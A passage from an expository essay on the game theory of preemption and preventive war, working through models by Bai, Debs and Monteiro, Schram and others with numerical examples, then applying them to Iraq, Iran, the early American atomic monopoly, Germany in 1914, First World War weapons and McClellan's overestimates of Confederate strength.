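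Bai probably exaggerates how often this happens. In Bai's illustrative example, a company gains 1 if the technology works and loses 1 if it doesn't. Moving second reduces the payoff by 0.7, and moving at the same time as the rival reduces it by 0.5. By Bai's formula, both companies could start production immediately if they thought the technology had a 75 percent chance of working. But a company could let its rival go first, keep learning without penalty until it was certain whether the technology worked, and get the second-place payoff of 0.3 if it did. Starting immediately is better than waiting in this way only if the chance of success is above 88 percent. The fear of losing first place is therefore a weaker reason to hurry when second place is still worth having.

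When finishing second is worse than staying out, learning is worthwhile only for a limited time. Suppose that the winner gains 100 if the technology works, the runner-up loses 50, and a company whose technology works waits two months on average for conclusive evidence that it does. Bai's formula then gives a maximum of about 2.2 months of research. A company that has found nothing by then should give up. Even good news after that would be useless, because the rival has probably found the same thing and acted on it. The limit does not depend on how optimistic the companies were at the start. Adding more rivals narrows the range of beliefs at which learning makes sense, unless the gap between the winner's and runner-up's payoffs also shrinks.

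Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study the case in which the first firm to invest wins everything. Firms learn for free, but competition makes them invest so early that they expect no profit. Letting them see each other's bad news doesn't help, because they learn faster but also invest sooner. If they can't see it, a firm that finds itself first has some reason to worry, because a rival that hasn't moved may have privately discovered that the project will fail. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The effects of rivalry on scientific progress under public vs private learning*, also find that rivalry reduces experimentation. But in their model, sharing results can lengthen the search when success is very doubtful and experiments rarely produce any.

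These models fit a race to develop a technology better than a confrontation between armies. In a technology race, the same discovery is good news for both sides, whereas learning that a rival is weak is good news only for the leader. Delay has drawbacks in both settings, but a rival that knows it is weak has less reason to move first, unless it thinks it is about to be attacked.

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) comes closer to the problem of unknown strength, because each player's strength grows at random and the other cannot see it. As time passes, each player becomes more afraid that the other is about to act, and so becomes willing to act with less strength. Even so, they generally wait longer than they would if they could see each other's strength, because then each would know when the other was getting close. In Bai's model, by contrast, secrecy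 about actions gives a company more reason to hurry, because the company cannot tell whether it has already lost the race.

### How people behave in such races

Experiments support the main prediction. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) found that competition drastically lowered the value at which people made an irreversible investment. In the working-paper version, 72 people played in groups of three, and only the first in each group to invest got anything. Changing how the investment's value moved, which ought to affect how long people wait, had a significant effect on when they invested if they were alone, but not if they had competitors.

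Scientists racing to publish behave similarly. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins, a field with objective measures of quality. Scientists finished the most promising proteins more than two months faster than the least promising ones, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The promising proteins might have been harder to work out well, but the pattern was weaker among government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that the race itself was partly responsible.

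The scientists also greatly overestimated the risk and harm of being beaten. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped* (2025) reports a survey in which Hill and Stein asked 877 structural biologists about the chance that a competitor would publish first. They guessed 27 percent, but the true figure was 3 percent. They also expected a scooped paper to lose 59 percent of its citations, when the actual loss was 21 percent.

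An error of that size would reverse the leader's decision in the earlier example. With a belief of 0.7, a persistence of 0.9 and a loss of 100 if the rival moves first, waiting is worth 38 when the chance of such a move is 3 percent, and about 4 when it is 27 percent. Acting now is worth 25 in both cases. A leader that shared the biologists' fears would attack when it should have waited. A government facing a new rival has far fewer past races to learn from than the biologists, who still misjudge the odds.

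### Who chooses the moment

The value of intelligence also depends on who controls the timing. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) models two armies that each prepare one of two plans. The first army wins if the plans match, and the second wins if they differ. Before fighting, each receives a report on the other's plan. In the basic version, they fight only if both are willing. Otherwise, both make new plans and start again.

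If each side's reports are right two-thirds of the time, each wins half the battles. A commander who forgets that the enemy is scouting too will expect to win two-thirds. Kuhle then gives the first army the initiative, which lets it force a battle whenever its report looks favourable. Its share of wins rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although its reports are no more accurate. The chance of a battle in any round also rises, from 2/9 to 1/2. If the first army can also refuse battles that the enemy wants, its share of wins rises to 4/5, because the enemy's reluctance to fight is evidence that the enemy expects to lose.

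The reports in this game are about plans, not strength, so the exact figures don't apply to a leader trying to measure its rival's strength. But the game does show why a leader has more reason to keep learning if it can choose when to act. It can then act on a good report before the rival escapes, while a leader without that choice may find that it has an advantage but be unable to use it.

Kuhle also finds that when both sides must agree to fight, better intelligence on both sides makes a battle less likely in each round. With perfect reports they would never fight, because one side would always see that it was about to lose and refuse. Hopenhayn and Squintani's players act sooner when they can see each other clearly, because either can end the game alone. Whether openness calms a rivalry therefore depends on whether one side can start the fight alone, and in war one side usually can.

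The leader may also lose the initiative by scouting. A rival that discovers spies in its laboratories or aircraft over its bases may conclude that the leader is preparing to attack. Hopenhayn and Squintani point to a similar danger in patent races, where firms whose results are likely to leak may grow more afraid of being beaten and file patents on smaller inventions.

In the running example, suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of striking first if it notices nothing, and the leader would lose 100 if struck. Waiting for the report is worth about 35, well above the 25 from acting now. If the scouting alarms the rival and raises that chance to 15 percent, waiting is worth only 21, and the leader should not have started scouting. A quieter source that is right 70 percent of the time and leaves the risk at 5 percent would be worth just over 25, so the leader would do better with this less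 accurate report than with scouting that alarms the rival. An alarmed rival may also start hiding its strength, which would make every later report less reliable.

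## Why attack a rival that is only suspected of arming?

In the examples so far, the rival is either weak or strong, and the leader only has to find out which. But a weak rival may be secretly building a weapon that will make it strong. Its decision to build one depends partly on whether it expects the leader to notice, so the leader's intelligence gathering affects whether the rival arms.

### What a war wastes

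A simple example illustrates Fearon's point that both sides should prefer some settlement to a costly war. Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing a prize worth 1. The leader has a 75 percent chance of winning a war, but the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to the leader and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to the rival. If the leader offers 0.2, the rival does as well as it would by fighting, and the leader keeps 0.8. In Powell's version, the side that makes the offer always gains what the war would have destroyed, here 0.2. If it knows the other side's strength, it therefore prefers to settle, however much it has to concede.

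Now suppose the two sides will divide another prize of the same size in the next period, and that by then the rival will have the 75 percent chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 0.6 to the rival, so the leader will have to concede 0.6 and keep 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.16 to the leader. An attack that keeps the rival weak is worth 0.6 now and 0.8 later, or 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32, so the leader should attack.

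Both sides could do at least as well without a war. If the rival promised to take only 0.2 in the next period too, the leader would get 1.52 and the rival would get as much as it would from the war. But once the rival is strong, it can get 0.6 by fighting, so the leader has no reason to believe the promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

Powell stresses large, rapid shifts in power. If fighting were going to be worth only 0.4 to the rival in the next period, the leader would lose less by letting the rival grow (0.18) than by attacking (0.2). Colin Krainin later showed that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, so a leader that has put up with a gradual decline for years may still attack.

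### Arming in secret

The rival in that example grows stronger without deciding to, as a country with a fast-growing economy may. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make.

If the leader could always detect such an investment in time, it could threaten to attack, and a rival that believed the threat would not waste its money. Debs and Monteiro show that peace then prevails, however large the shift in power would have been. The leader does not need the rival to promise not to arm, because it can see the project and stop it. War becomes possible only when the rival might arm without being detected in time.

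In the model, the rival can invest k in a weapon that will be ready in the next period. If it does, the leader detects the project with probability p_s. If the leader detects nothing, either the rival is not arming or its project has gone undetected. The leader then chooses between attacking, which stops the project, and making the rival an offer.

Fighting is worth w_T(0) to a rival without the weapon and w_T(1) to a rival with it. It is worth w_D(0) to the leader while the rival has no weapon. The effect of arming is δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)], where δ is the discount factor. This is how much the rival gains in the next period if the leader does not stop it. The cost of preventive war is what the war destroys, 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0). With the numbers above, the effect of arming is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.36 and the cost of preventive war is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2. Let k be 0.1.

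If the effect of arming were smaller than k, the rival would not bother to arm. If it were smaller than the cost of preventive war, the leader would let the rival arm. Neither is true here, since 0.36 is larger than both 0.1 and 0.2, so peace depends on the signal. A rival that arms pays k whatever happens but gains only if the leader misses the project. It therefore has no reason to arm if

(1 − p_s) × δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k.

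In the example, (1 − p_s) × 0.36 must be no more than 0.1, so p_s must be at least about 0.72. When the leader sees no sign of a project, it can safely leave its rival alone if it would catch three projects out of four, but not if it would catch only two out of three.

### When the leader might miss the project

Below 0.72, the only stable outcome is one in which the rival sometimes arms and the leader sometimes attacks without evidence of arming. If the leader never attacked without evidence, the rival would arm. If the rival always armed, the leader would attack even without evidence. But if the leader always attacked, the rival would save its money by not arming, and the leader would have no reason to attack.

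Debs and Monteiro give formulas for both in their online appendix. The rival arms with probability

q = 1 / [p_s + (1 − p_s) × (effect of arming / cost of preventive war)]

and a leader that has seen nothing keeps the peace with probability

r = k / [(1 − p_s) × effect of arming].

If the leader has a 0.5 chance of detecting arming (p_s), the rival arms with probability q = 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8), or 0.71. The leader attacks whenever it catches the rival arming. When it sees nothing, it holds back with probability r = 0.1/0.18, or 0.56, and attacks the other 44 percent of the time. War breaks out 64 percent of the time. In one in five of these wars, the rival was not arming, and Debs and Monteiro call such wars mistaken.

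| Chance of detecting the project | Rival arms | Leader attacks after seeing nothing | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | never | never | never | none |
| 0.7 | 81% | 7% | 60% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 44% | 64% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 69% | 71% | 41% |

Between the first two rows, the chance of detection falls only from 0.75 to 0.7, but war goes from impossible to more likely than not. In reality, neither side would know the chance of detection so exactly, and the change would be more gradual. Even so, the model suggests that a leader's confidence in its intelligence matters far more near the threshold than elsewhere.

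The rival arms less often as the leader's intelligence gets worse, which may also seem odd. After seeing nothing, the leader is willing either to attack or to hold off only if it thinks there is a 56 percent chance (0.2/0.36) that the rival is arming. When detection is poor, seeing nothing barely lowers the leader's suspicion, so it stays at 56 percent even if the rival arms only 58 percent of the time. Better detection makes seeing nothing more reassuring, so the rival has to arm much more often to keep the leader's suspicion at that level.

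When the leader's intelligence falls below the threshold needed to deter the rival, the leader bears the whole loss. Its expected payoff is 1.32, no better than if it attacked outright, compared with 1.52 above the threshold. The rival gets 0.38 in both cases. Good intelligence is valuable here mainly because it changes what the rival does, whereas information is valuable to a lone decision-maker because it can change their own decision. Better surveillance therefore deters the rival only if the rival knows about it.

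### Why more effective attacks are more often mistaken

Debs and Monteiro find that when a leader has better weapons, a larger share of its wars are mistaken, which is the opposite of what one would expect. In a longer version of their model, an attack prevents the rival from arming for N periods, so a higher N means a more effective attack. As N rises, war becomes possible in more situations. Where war was already possible, it becomes less likely, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises.

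A more effective attack spreads its losses over more years of safety, so it works like a less destructive one. At a discount factor of 0.9, a war that destroys 0.2 amounts to a loss of about 0.11 per period if it stops the rival for one further period, and about 0.03 if it stops the rival for ten.

In the two-period example, with the chance of detection at 0.5, suppose the cost of preventive war falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The rival is more afraid of an attack and arms only 43 percent of the time instead of 71 percent. But when the leader sees nothing, it still attacks 44 percent of the time, because that rate depends on k and the chance of detection, not on the cost of war. The chance of war falls slightly, from 64 to 57 percent. The share of wars that are mistaken rises from 20 to 44 percent, because more of the rivals that the leader attacks on suspicion have not armed.

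This part of the theory is the hardest to take literally, because the leader attacks at whatever rate keeps the rival undecided about arming, and no cabinet chooses a war that way. It is easier to defend a looser reading, in which rivals are less likely to arm against a leader that can strike easily, and if the leader's suspicions don't fall accordingly, more of its targets will not have been arming. Debs and Monteiro use the result to explain why powerful states attack weak ones on ambiguous evidence.

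### Buying the rival off

William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, objected that the leader could instead offer the rival concessions in exchange for not arming. He argued that the rival would accept slightly less than it would get with the weapon, because it would save the expense of building one. This works even if the leader cannot see whether the rival is arming. It fails only if the concessions would leave the leader with less than it could get by fighting.

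That exception may cover many of the cases that matter. Debs and Monteiro point out that concessions make an attack more attractive, because a successful attack disarms the rival and ends the need for concessions. Suppose the running example repeats indefinitely, the leader detects half of all projects, and an attack stops the rival for one further period. By their formulas, the rival would refrain from arming only if it received at least 0.38 of the prize in every period, but the leader would rather fight than give up more than 0.29.

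Spaniel thinks weapons inspections can close a gap like this. Inspectors watch the cheapest places to build a weapon, because those are the most likely sites, and the rival then has to build somewhere more expensive. As the cost of building, k, rises, the rival will settle for less. In the example, however, k would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 before a bargain became possible. Raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.75 would also make a bargain possible, with k still at 0.1, so at least in this example inspectors help much more by finding weapons projects than by making them more expensive.

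### A rival that refuses inspection

A rival that is not arming might refuse inspections even when they could prevent a mistaken war. In the model of Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, opening its facilities can damage a government's standing at home or expose its weakness to other enemies. Some governments would open up to avoid an attack, while others would rather be attacked, and the leader does not know which kind it faces. The leader's intelligence can also miss a weapons programme or report one that does not exist, whereas the signal in Debs and Monteiro's model never gives a false alarm.

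Jelnov and colleagues find that more accurate intelligence makes the leader less eager to attack, even when it indicates that the rival has the bomb. They attribute this to the effect on the rival, which is less likely to build a bomb if it expects to be caught. The leader then presumably has more reason to suspect that an alarm is false.

Their model also allows what they call a tragic outcome, in which the rival is not building a bomb and the leader's intelligence correctly reports this, but the rival refuses inspection and the leader attacks anyway. For example, suppose the leader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival that refuses inspection is building a bomb. Its intelligence, which is right 80 percent of the time, then reports that there is no bomb. This lowers the chance to 27 percent. If the leader thinks missing a bomb would be three times as bad as attacking an unarmed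 rival, it will still attack.

Both models imply that poor intelligence makes war more likely, but that conclusion depends on what the leader fears. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their work with a 2008 model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, in which an opportunistic leader wants to attack only if the rival does not have the weapon. A weak rival can then deter an attack by leaving the leader uncertain, so it is less likely to build the weapon. Baliga and Sjöström's model seems to fit a weapon that is ready to use, and the other two fit a project that the leader can still destroy.

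### Cheap strikes and bolder rivals

The leader may also have an option short of war, such as bombing a single site or disabling it with a cyberattack. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) calls this "hassling". In 2007, for example, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in secret.

A limited strike can prevent a war by slowing the rival down, but Schram finds that a leader can end up worse off by becoming better at such strikes. In Schram's model, the leader sees the rival's project, but the rival does not know how much the leader will tolerate because it cannot fully observe the leader's ability to carry out limited strikes. This differs from Debs and Monteiro's model, where the rival does not know whether the leader will see its project.

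Better strike capabilities can harm the leader in two ways, and Schram shows that for a broad class of models there are no others. First, they can embolden the rival. If arming 10 percent faster makes war 10 percent more likely, the rival may decide against it. But if the leader is good at limited strikes and will usually choose them over war, the rival might be able to arm 90 percent faster for the same added risk of war. Second, they can make the leader predictable. A leader that might go to war can bluff, and the rival holds back to be safe. Once the leader is known to be very good at limited strikes, the rival expects those instead, and the bluff stops working. Schram adds that a state may therefore be right to turn down a better strike capability even if it is free.

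A successful strike complicates the case for acting early and on a small scale, because the rival learns from it what to expect next time. Schram's main example is Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American bombing of Iraqi weapons facilities in 1998, after Iraq had turned away weapons inspectors. Schram argues that the operation led Saddam Hussein to expect another limited strike in 2003, and that if the United States had been worse at such strikes, he might have feared an invasion and been more open. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what Saddam would have done in circumstances that never arose.

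### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to stop a weapons programme that turned out not to exist. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that their theory can explain the invasion without assuming that anyone acted irrationally. American officials thought that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be safe from any attempt to remove Saddam, so they expected the effect of arming to be large. After the easy victory of 1991, they expected the cost of war to be low. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had made them less confident that the intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, which in the model means a lower p_s. UN inspectors returned to Iraq after almost four years away, but their findings were ambiguous.

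Debs and Monteiro use the same reasoning to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. In a war, North Korea could have done terrible damage with its conventional weapons. The United States also had few military options against North Korea even before the North got the bomb, so arming made less difference.

Debs and Monteiro describe the invasion of Iraq as a textbook case of the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which held that the United States should treat some unlikely but disastrous threats as certain. In their model, a leader attacks on suspicion only if the chance that the rival is arming is at least the harm from war divided by the harm from letting the rival arm. To attack on a 1 percent chance, the leader must think that letting the rival arm would be a hundred times as bad as the war. Debs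 and Monteiro do say that officials expected the war to be orders of magnitude less harmful than living with a nuclear-armed Saddam. But they admit that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought so, and the reasons for that belief may be most of the explanation for the war.

### Was Washington uncertain?

The political scientist David Lake had already given a different account in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), where he blamed self-deluding beliefs in both Washington and Baghdad for the Iraq War. In a reply to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he asked where the uncertainty was, since nearly everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. A theory based on uncertainty cannot explain why a government attacked when it was certain but mistaken.

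Debs and Monteiro answered that American officials were not certain that Saddam was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of catching him if he tried later. A commenter on the exchange noticed that the two sides were using "certain" differently. Lake meant how strongly officials believed something, while Debs and Monteiro mostly meant how much the evidence proved, so officials could be certain in Lake's sense but not in theirs.

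Better evidence about a rival may not help if leaders overestimate its precision. Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty about an opponent makes war less likely when the available information justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders exaggerate how precise their information is. Schub expects this error to be most common when leaders have no combat experience and when diplomatic officials have no part in the estimates. The model excludes this error because it assumes that the leader always draws the right conclusion from the signal.

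The last weeks before the invasion are a partial test of whether uncertainty caused the war. If it did, new evidence that Iraq was not arming should have made the United States hesitate. Spaniel points out that by mid-February 2003 about 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait and Saddam had begun to cooperate. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later recalled that the Iraqis had become almost frantic in submitting material and finding people to interview. The Bush administration still went ahead with the invasion.

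Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix wrote this later, in his memoirs, and that his reports to the UN were ambiguous right up to the war. They add that even proof that Iraq had no programme in March 2003 might not have prevented the war, because the United States would still have feared missing a later one. Their point about the memoirs is reasonable. But if fear of a future programme is enough to explain the war, the case cannot test their explanation, because no inspection result could have counted against it. Lake's account seems to fit better on the narrower question of how Washington treated new information.

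### Why Saddam kept people guessing

Saddam had good reason to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction, yet for years he obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it. Lake argues that he did so because he wanted both Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority to think he might be armed. Jelnov and colleagues add that many people even in his ruling circle believed he had such weapons, and that he did not expect ground forces to reach the heart of Iraq. Spaniel suggests, much as Schram does, that Saddam may have been willing to tolerate occasional American bombing to keep up the bluff.

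These explanations are compatible, and all concern things that Debs and Monteiro's two-player model leaves out. Debs and Monteiro accept that misperception and Saddam's several audiences belong in any full description of what happened. But because war can occur in their model without these factors, they say that the factors were not necessary and so "not really" causes. That test is too strict, because a factor can cause an event that could have happened without it, just as a dropped cigarette can cause a forest fire in a summer dry enough for lightning to have started one.

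### The cost of the war, and who paid it

Lake's most damaging objection concerns the cost of the war. The Bush administration judged success by whether it removed Saddam, and did not consider the anarchy that might follow or what it would take to govern the country. In the running example, the leader considers attacking because the cost of preventive war, 0.2, is below the effect of arming, 0.36. If the true cost is 0.4, the leader should let the rival arm, however poor its intelligence is. A leader that underestimates the cost can therefore apply the model correctly and still fight a war it should have avoided.

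Lake suspects that the omission was deliberate, because an honest estimate would have lost the war much of its public support. Models that treat a country as a single decision-maker cannot represent this. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Powell notes that a struggle between factions inside a country can lead to fighting even where the two states would have stayed at peace if each had acted as a single decision-maker.

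The costs a government counts may also depend on who is in charge. In a comment on Lake's reply, Elizabeth Saunders argued that George W. Bush did not consider the war's aftermath because he disdained nation-building, and that Al Gore, who thought nation-building essential, might have considered it and stayed out of Iraq. Debs and Monteiro reply that support for the war was broad, and that scholars still disagree about what Gore would have done.

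### The same question in Iran

In 2013 Debs and Monteiro also applied their theory to a possible war with Iran, and advised against attacking its nuclear programme. Some of the main facilities were near cities or deep underground, so even a limited strike would be costly, and they thought it very unlikely to end the programme. They also expected an Iranian bomb to change relatively little, because the United States and Israel had strong nuclear deterrents.

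The United States and Israel attacked anyway, in June 2025 and again in March 2026. Their leaders may have thought the cost had fallen or the danger had grown. The theory allows for either, so it is hard to say whether the attacks count against it. The prediction about limited strikes is easier to check. Modern Diplomacy's *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a commentary published during the second campaign, noted that the first had left the location of Iran's nuclear material uncertain, and judged that the second had made this uncertainty worse. In Debs and Monteiro's model, an attack always stops the project for a known time. If a real attack scatters the project instead, later work may be harder to detect, which by the model's logic makes another war more likely.

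## What did holders of past leads do?

In these models, the leader knows the chance that its lead will survive. Real leaders have had to guess both that chance and their rival's strength. Historians can now compare what some of them believed with what was true. They can't yet do this fully for the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025, because many of the facts are still unknown.

### The American atomic monopoly

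The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949, and for most of that time it had very few of them.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The American figures come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are outside researchers' estimates. Even the American figures overstate what the country could have done in the early years. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that all 13 bombs in the 1947 stockpile were unassembled, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The American lead kept growing after the monopoly ended, from 169 bombs in 1949 to about 1,550 in 1954, but the ratio fell from about 60 to one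 in 1950 to 11 to one in 1954.

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Bas and Coe (2012) report in *Arms Diffusion and War* that the intelligence agencies thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date, but the Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb on 29 August. The agencies knew little about the Soviet programme's progress and did not realise how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme. Some analysts also wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the market in fissile material.

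Some people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. The Office of Net Assessment study names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a logic in attacking Stalin's Soviet Union during the American atomic monopoly. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that the idea was also considered at senior levels of the American military. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that the country could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs for President Truman's attention and did not argue against them. James Forrestal, the defense secretary, added a letter about making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

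The best-known public calls for preventive war came after the first Soviet atomic test, when the American lead was clearly running out. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said Americans should pay any price for peace, even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, then recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him.

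Truman may have been tempted by preventive war himself. In June 1946 he wrote a private note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. But he never made it his policy, and he wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

Historians disagree about why he held back. Some stress military weakness, including Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988). The United States had sent most of its army home, had too few bombs for the number of Soviet targets, and did not know enough about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it with a smaller strike. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. George Quester and Scott Silverstone put more weight on morality, since an unprovoked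 attack would probably have killed millions of civilians. The Office of Net Assessment study also gives moral aversion as probably the most important reason, and adds that the diplomat George Kennan expected Stalin to take fewer risks than Hitler had.

Another reason, Bas and Coe suggest, is that the government thought it had time. They point out that the country's weakness was partly a choice, since the United States needed only two years to rearm once it began in 1950 and could have done the same in 1946. An example with invented numbers shows why a government might wait. Suppose that the leader would lose 100 in a preventive war and 300 if its rival had the bomb, and that it counts next year's losses at 90 percent of this year's. If it attacks now, it loses 100. If it waits a year, it loses 90 by attacking a rival that still has no bomb, or 270 if the rival has one. Waiting is better as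 long as the chance of a bomb within the year is below about 5.6 percent, and American analysts thought the chance for 1949 was very low.

Bas and Coe admit that they cannot tell from their model which explanation is right, because a government would have neglected to prepare whether it thought war too costly or thought it could wait. The years after 1949 provide a little more evidence. Officials could no longer expect a delay before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and they took preventive war more seriously, as Bas and Coe's account would predict, but they still did not attack. According to Trachtenberg, the government felt too weak for a showdown in 1950 and became more willing to escalate the Korean War as its forces expanded. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memo to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment.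 His National Security Council ruled out preventive war in a policy statement at the end of 1954. By then the United States was far better armed than in 1949, so neither early weakness nor the belief that it had time can be the whole explanation.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war, but Bas and Coe argue that the end of the American nuclear monopoly made Stalin much bolder. They say he had avoided provoking Washington too far while he lacked the bomb. Their clearest example of the change is his support for North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

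### Germany in 1905 and 1914

Germany passed up its best opportunity for war in 1905 and went to war in 1914, when its advantage was smaller. In 1905 Germany was in a dispute with France over Morocco, and France's ally Russia could do little to help because it was losing a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the German general staff, correctly judged that Russia could not fight another major war for some time.

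Historians still argue about whether Schlieffen urged an attack on France. If he did, the Kaiser and his chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, did not take the advice. Instead, they tried to use the lead as a threat by demanding an international conference on Morocco, which they hoped would divide France from Britain. When the conference met in 1906, Germany had hardly any support except from Austria-Hungary, and Britain and France drew closer.

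By 1914 Russia had recovered. A new programme was due to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry troops to the German border faster. Levy notes that German generals were confident of beating Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. The German foreign minister later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight while it could still win.

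Germany's generals had read Russia's plans correctly, though nobody can know whether Russia would have completed them. Workers in St Petersburg were on strike in July 1914, and the Tsar fell in 1917, the year the Germans feared most. His fall does not prove the fear wrong, because the war did much to bring him down. Germany more clearly misjudged its own strength in 1914. Its war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize, and the plan failed at the Marne in September.

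In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. During the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 it had mostly urged the Austrians to hold back. This shift fits the timing models' prediction that a state with a lead will fight over smaller stakes as its advantage runs out, although historians disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia mattered compared with its other motives. According to Levy, German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that it would take the blame. Levy also asks why Russia, which stood to gain from delay, didn't try to postpone the war until its army was ready. The war killed about two million German soldiers and ended the German Empire.

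### Gas at Ypres and tanks on the Somme

The First World War also produced two new weapons that armies first used in small numbers. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. The defenders had no masks. Their commanders had received warnings, including one from a German deserter, but had done little about them.

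German commanders disagreed about how long their advantage in chlorine gas would last. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and could use it more often because the prevailing wind favored them. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, wanted to test the gas and to distract attention from an offensive he was preparing in the east. The gas opened a gap about four miles wide, but Falkenhayn had provided no large reserve to exploit it, and the Germans advanced about two miles and dug in. Allied soldiers had makeshift masks within days, and the British released their own chlorine at Loos five months later. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led the German project, reportedly complained that a large attack would have won the war.

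The British faced the same choice with the tank in 1916. They had ordered 150, and about 50 were in France by September. Germany had nothing similar and did not know the tanks were coming. In February, Ernest Swinton, one of the tank's originators, had advised the army to keep tanks secret until it could launch one large attack, rather than use them in small batches. Douglas Haig, the British commander, decided he could not wait. In August he wrote that it would be "folly not to use every means at my disposal" in the year's main effort.

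On 15 September, 49 tanks set out for the front and about 32 reached their starting points. Only nine went ahead of the infantry as planned. They helped take the village of Flers, and the attack gained a little over a mile but did not break through. Churchill later wrote that the army had revealed a priceless idea to the Germans for the sake of a few ruined villages.

Haig's defenders reply that the army could only learn how to use tanks by using them. The earlier examples covered only what a leader learns about its rival by waiting for a report, but the British also needed to learn about their own weapon. A third of the tanks failed before the fighting began, and an army that had saved up a thousand of the same model would have had the same trouble on a much larger scale. Longer trials in England might have exposed many of the mechanical faults, but the British could learn only in battle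 how tanks and infantry would work together under fire and how the Germans would respond.

The Germans responded slowly, which weakens Churchill's complaint. They issued armour-piercing bullets and dug wider trenches, but built only about 20 tanks of their own during the war. In November 1917, fourteen months after Flers, the British attacked at Cambrai with more than 400 tanks and still surprised the Germans. They advanced up to five miles on the first day, partly because of new artillery methods, before German counterattacks recovered most of the ground. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the tank turned out to have much more stealth than gas because it remained useful long after its first use, though Haig could not have known this in 1916.

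### McClellan in 1862

George McClellan commanded the Army of the Potomac, the Union's main eastern force in the American Civil War. He had the larger army throughout his campaigns of 1862 but was usually convinced that the Confederates outnumbered him.

| Place and date | McClellan's figure for the enemy | Historians' figure | McClellan's own army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Washington, October 1861 | 150,000 | about 45,000 | more than 100,000 |
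| Yorktown, early April 1862 | at least 100,000, once reinforcements arrived | about 13,000 at the time | about 55,000 |
| Richmond, late June 1862 | 200,000 | about 90,000 | about 105,000 |
| Antietam, September 1862 | 120,000 | about 40,000 | at least 75,000 |

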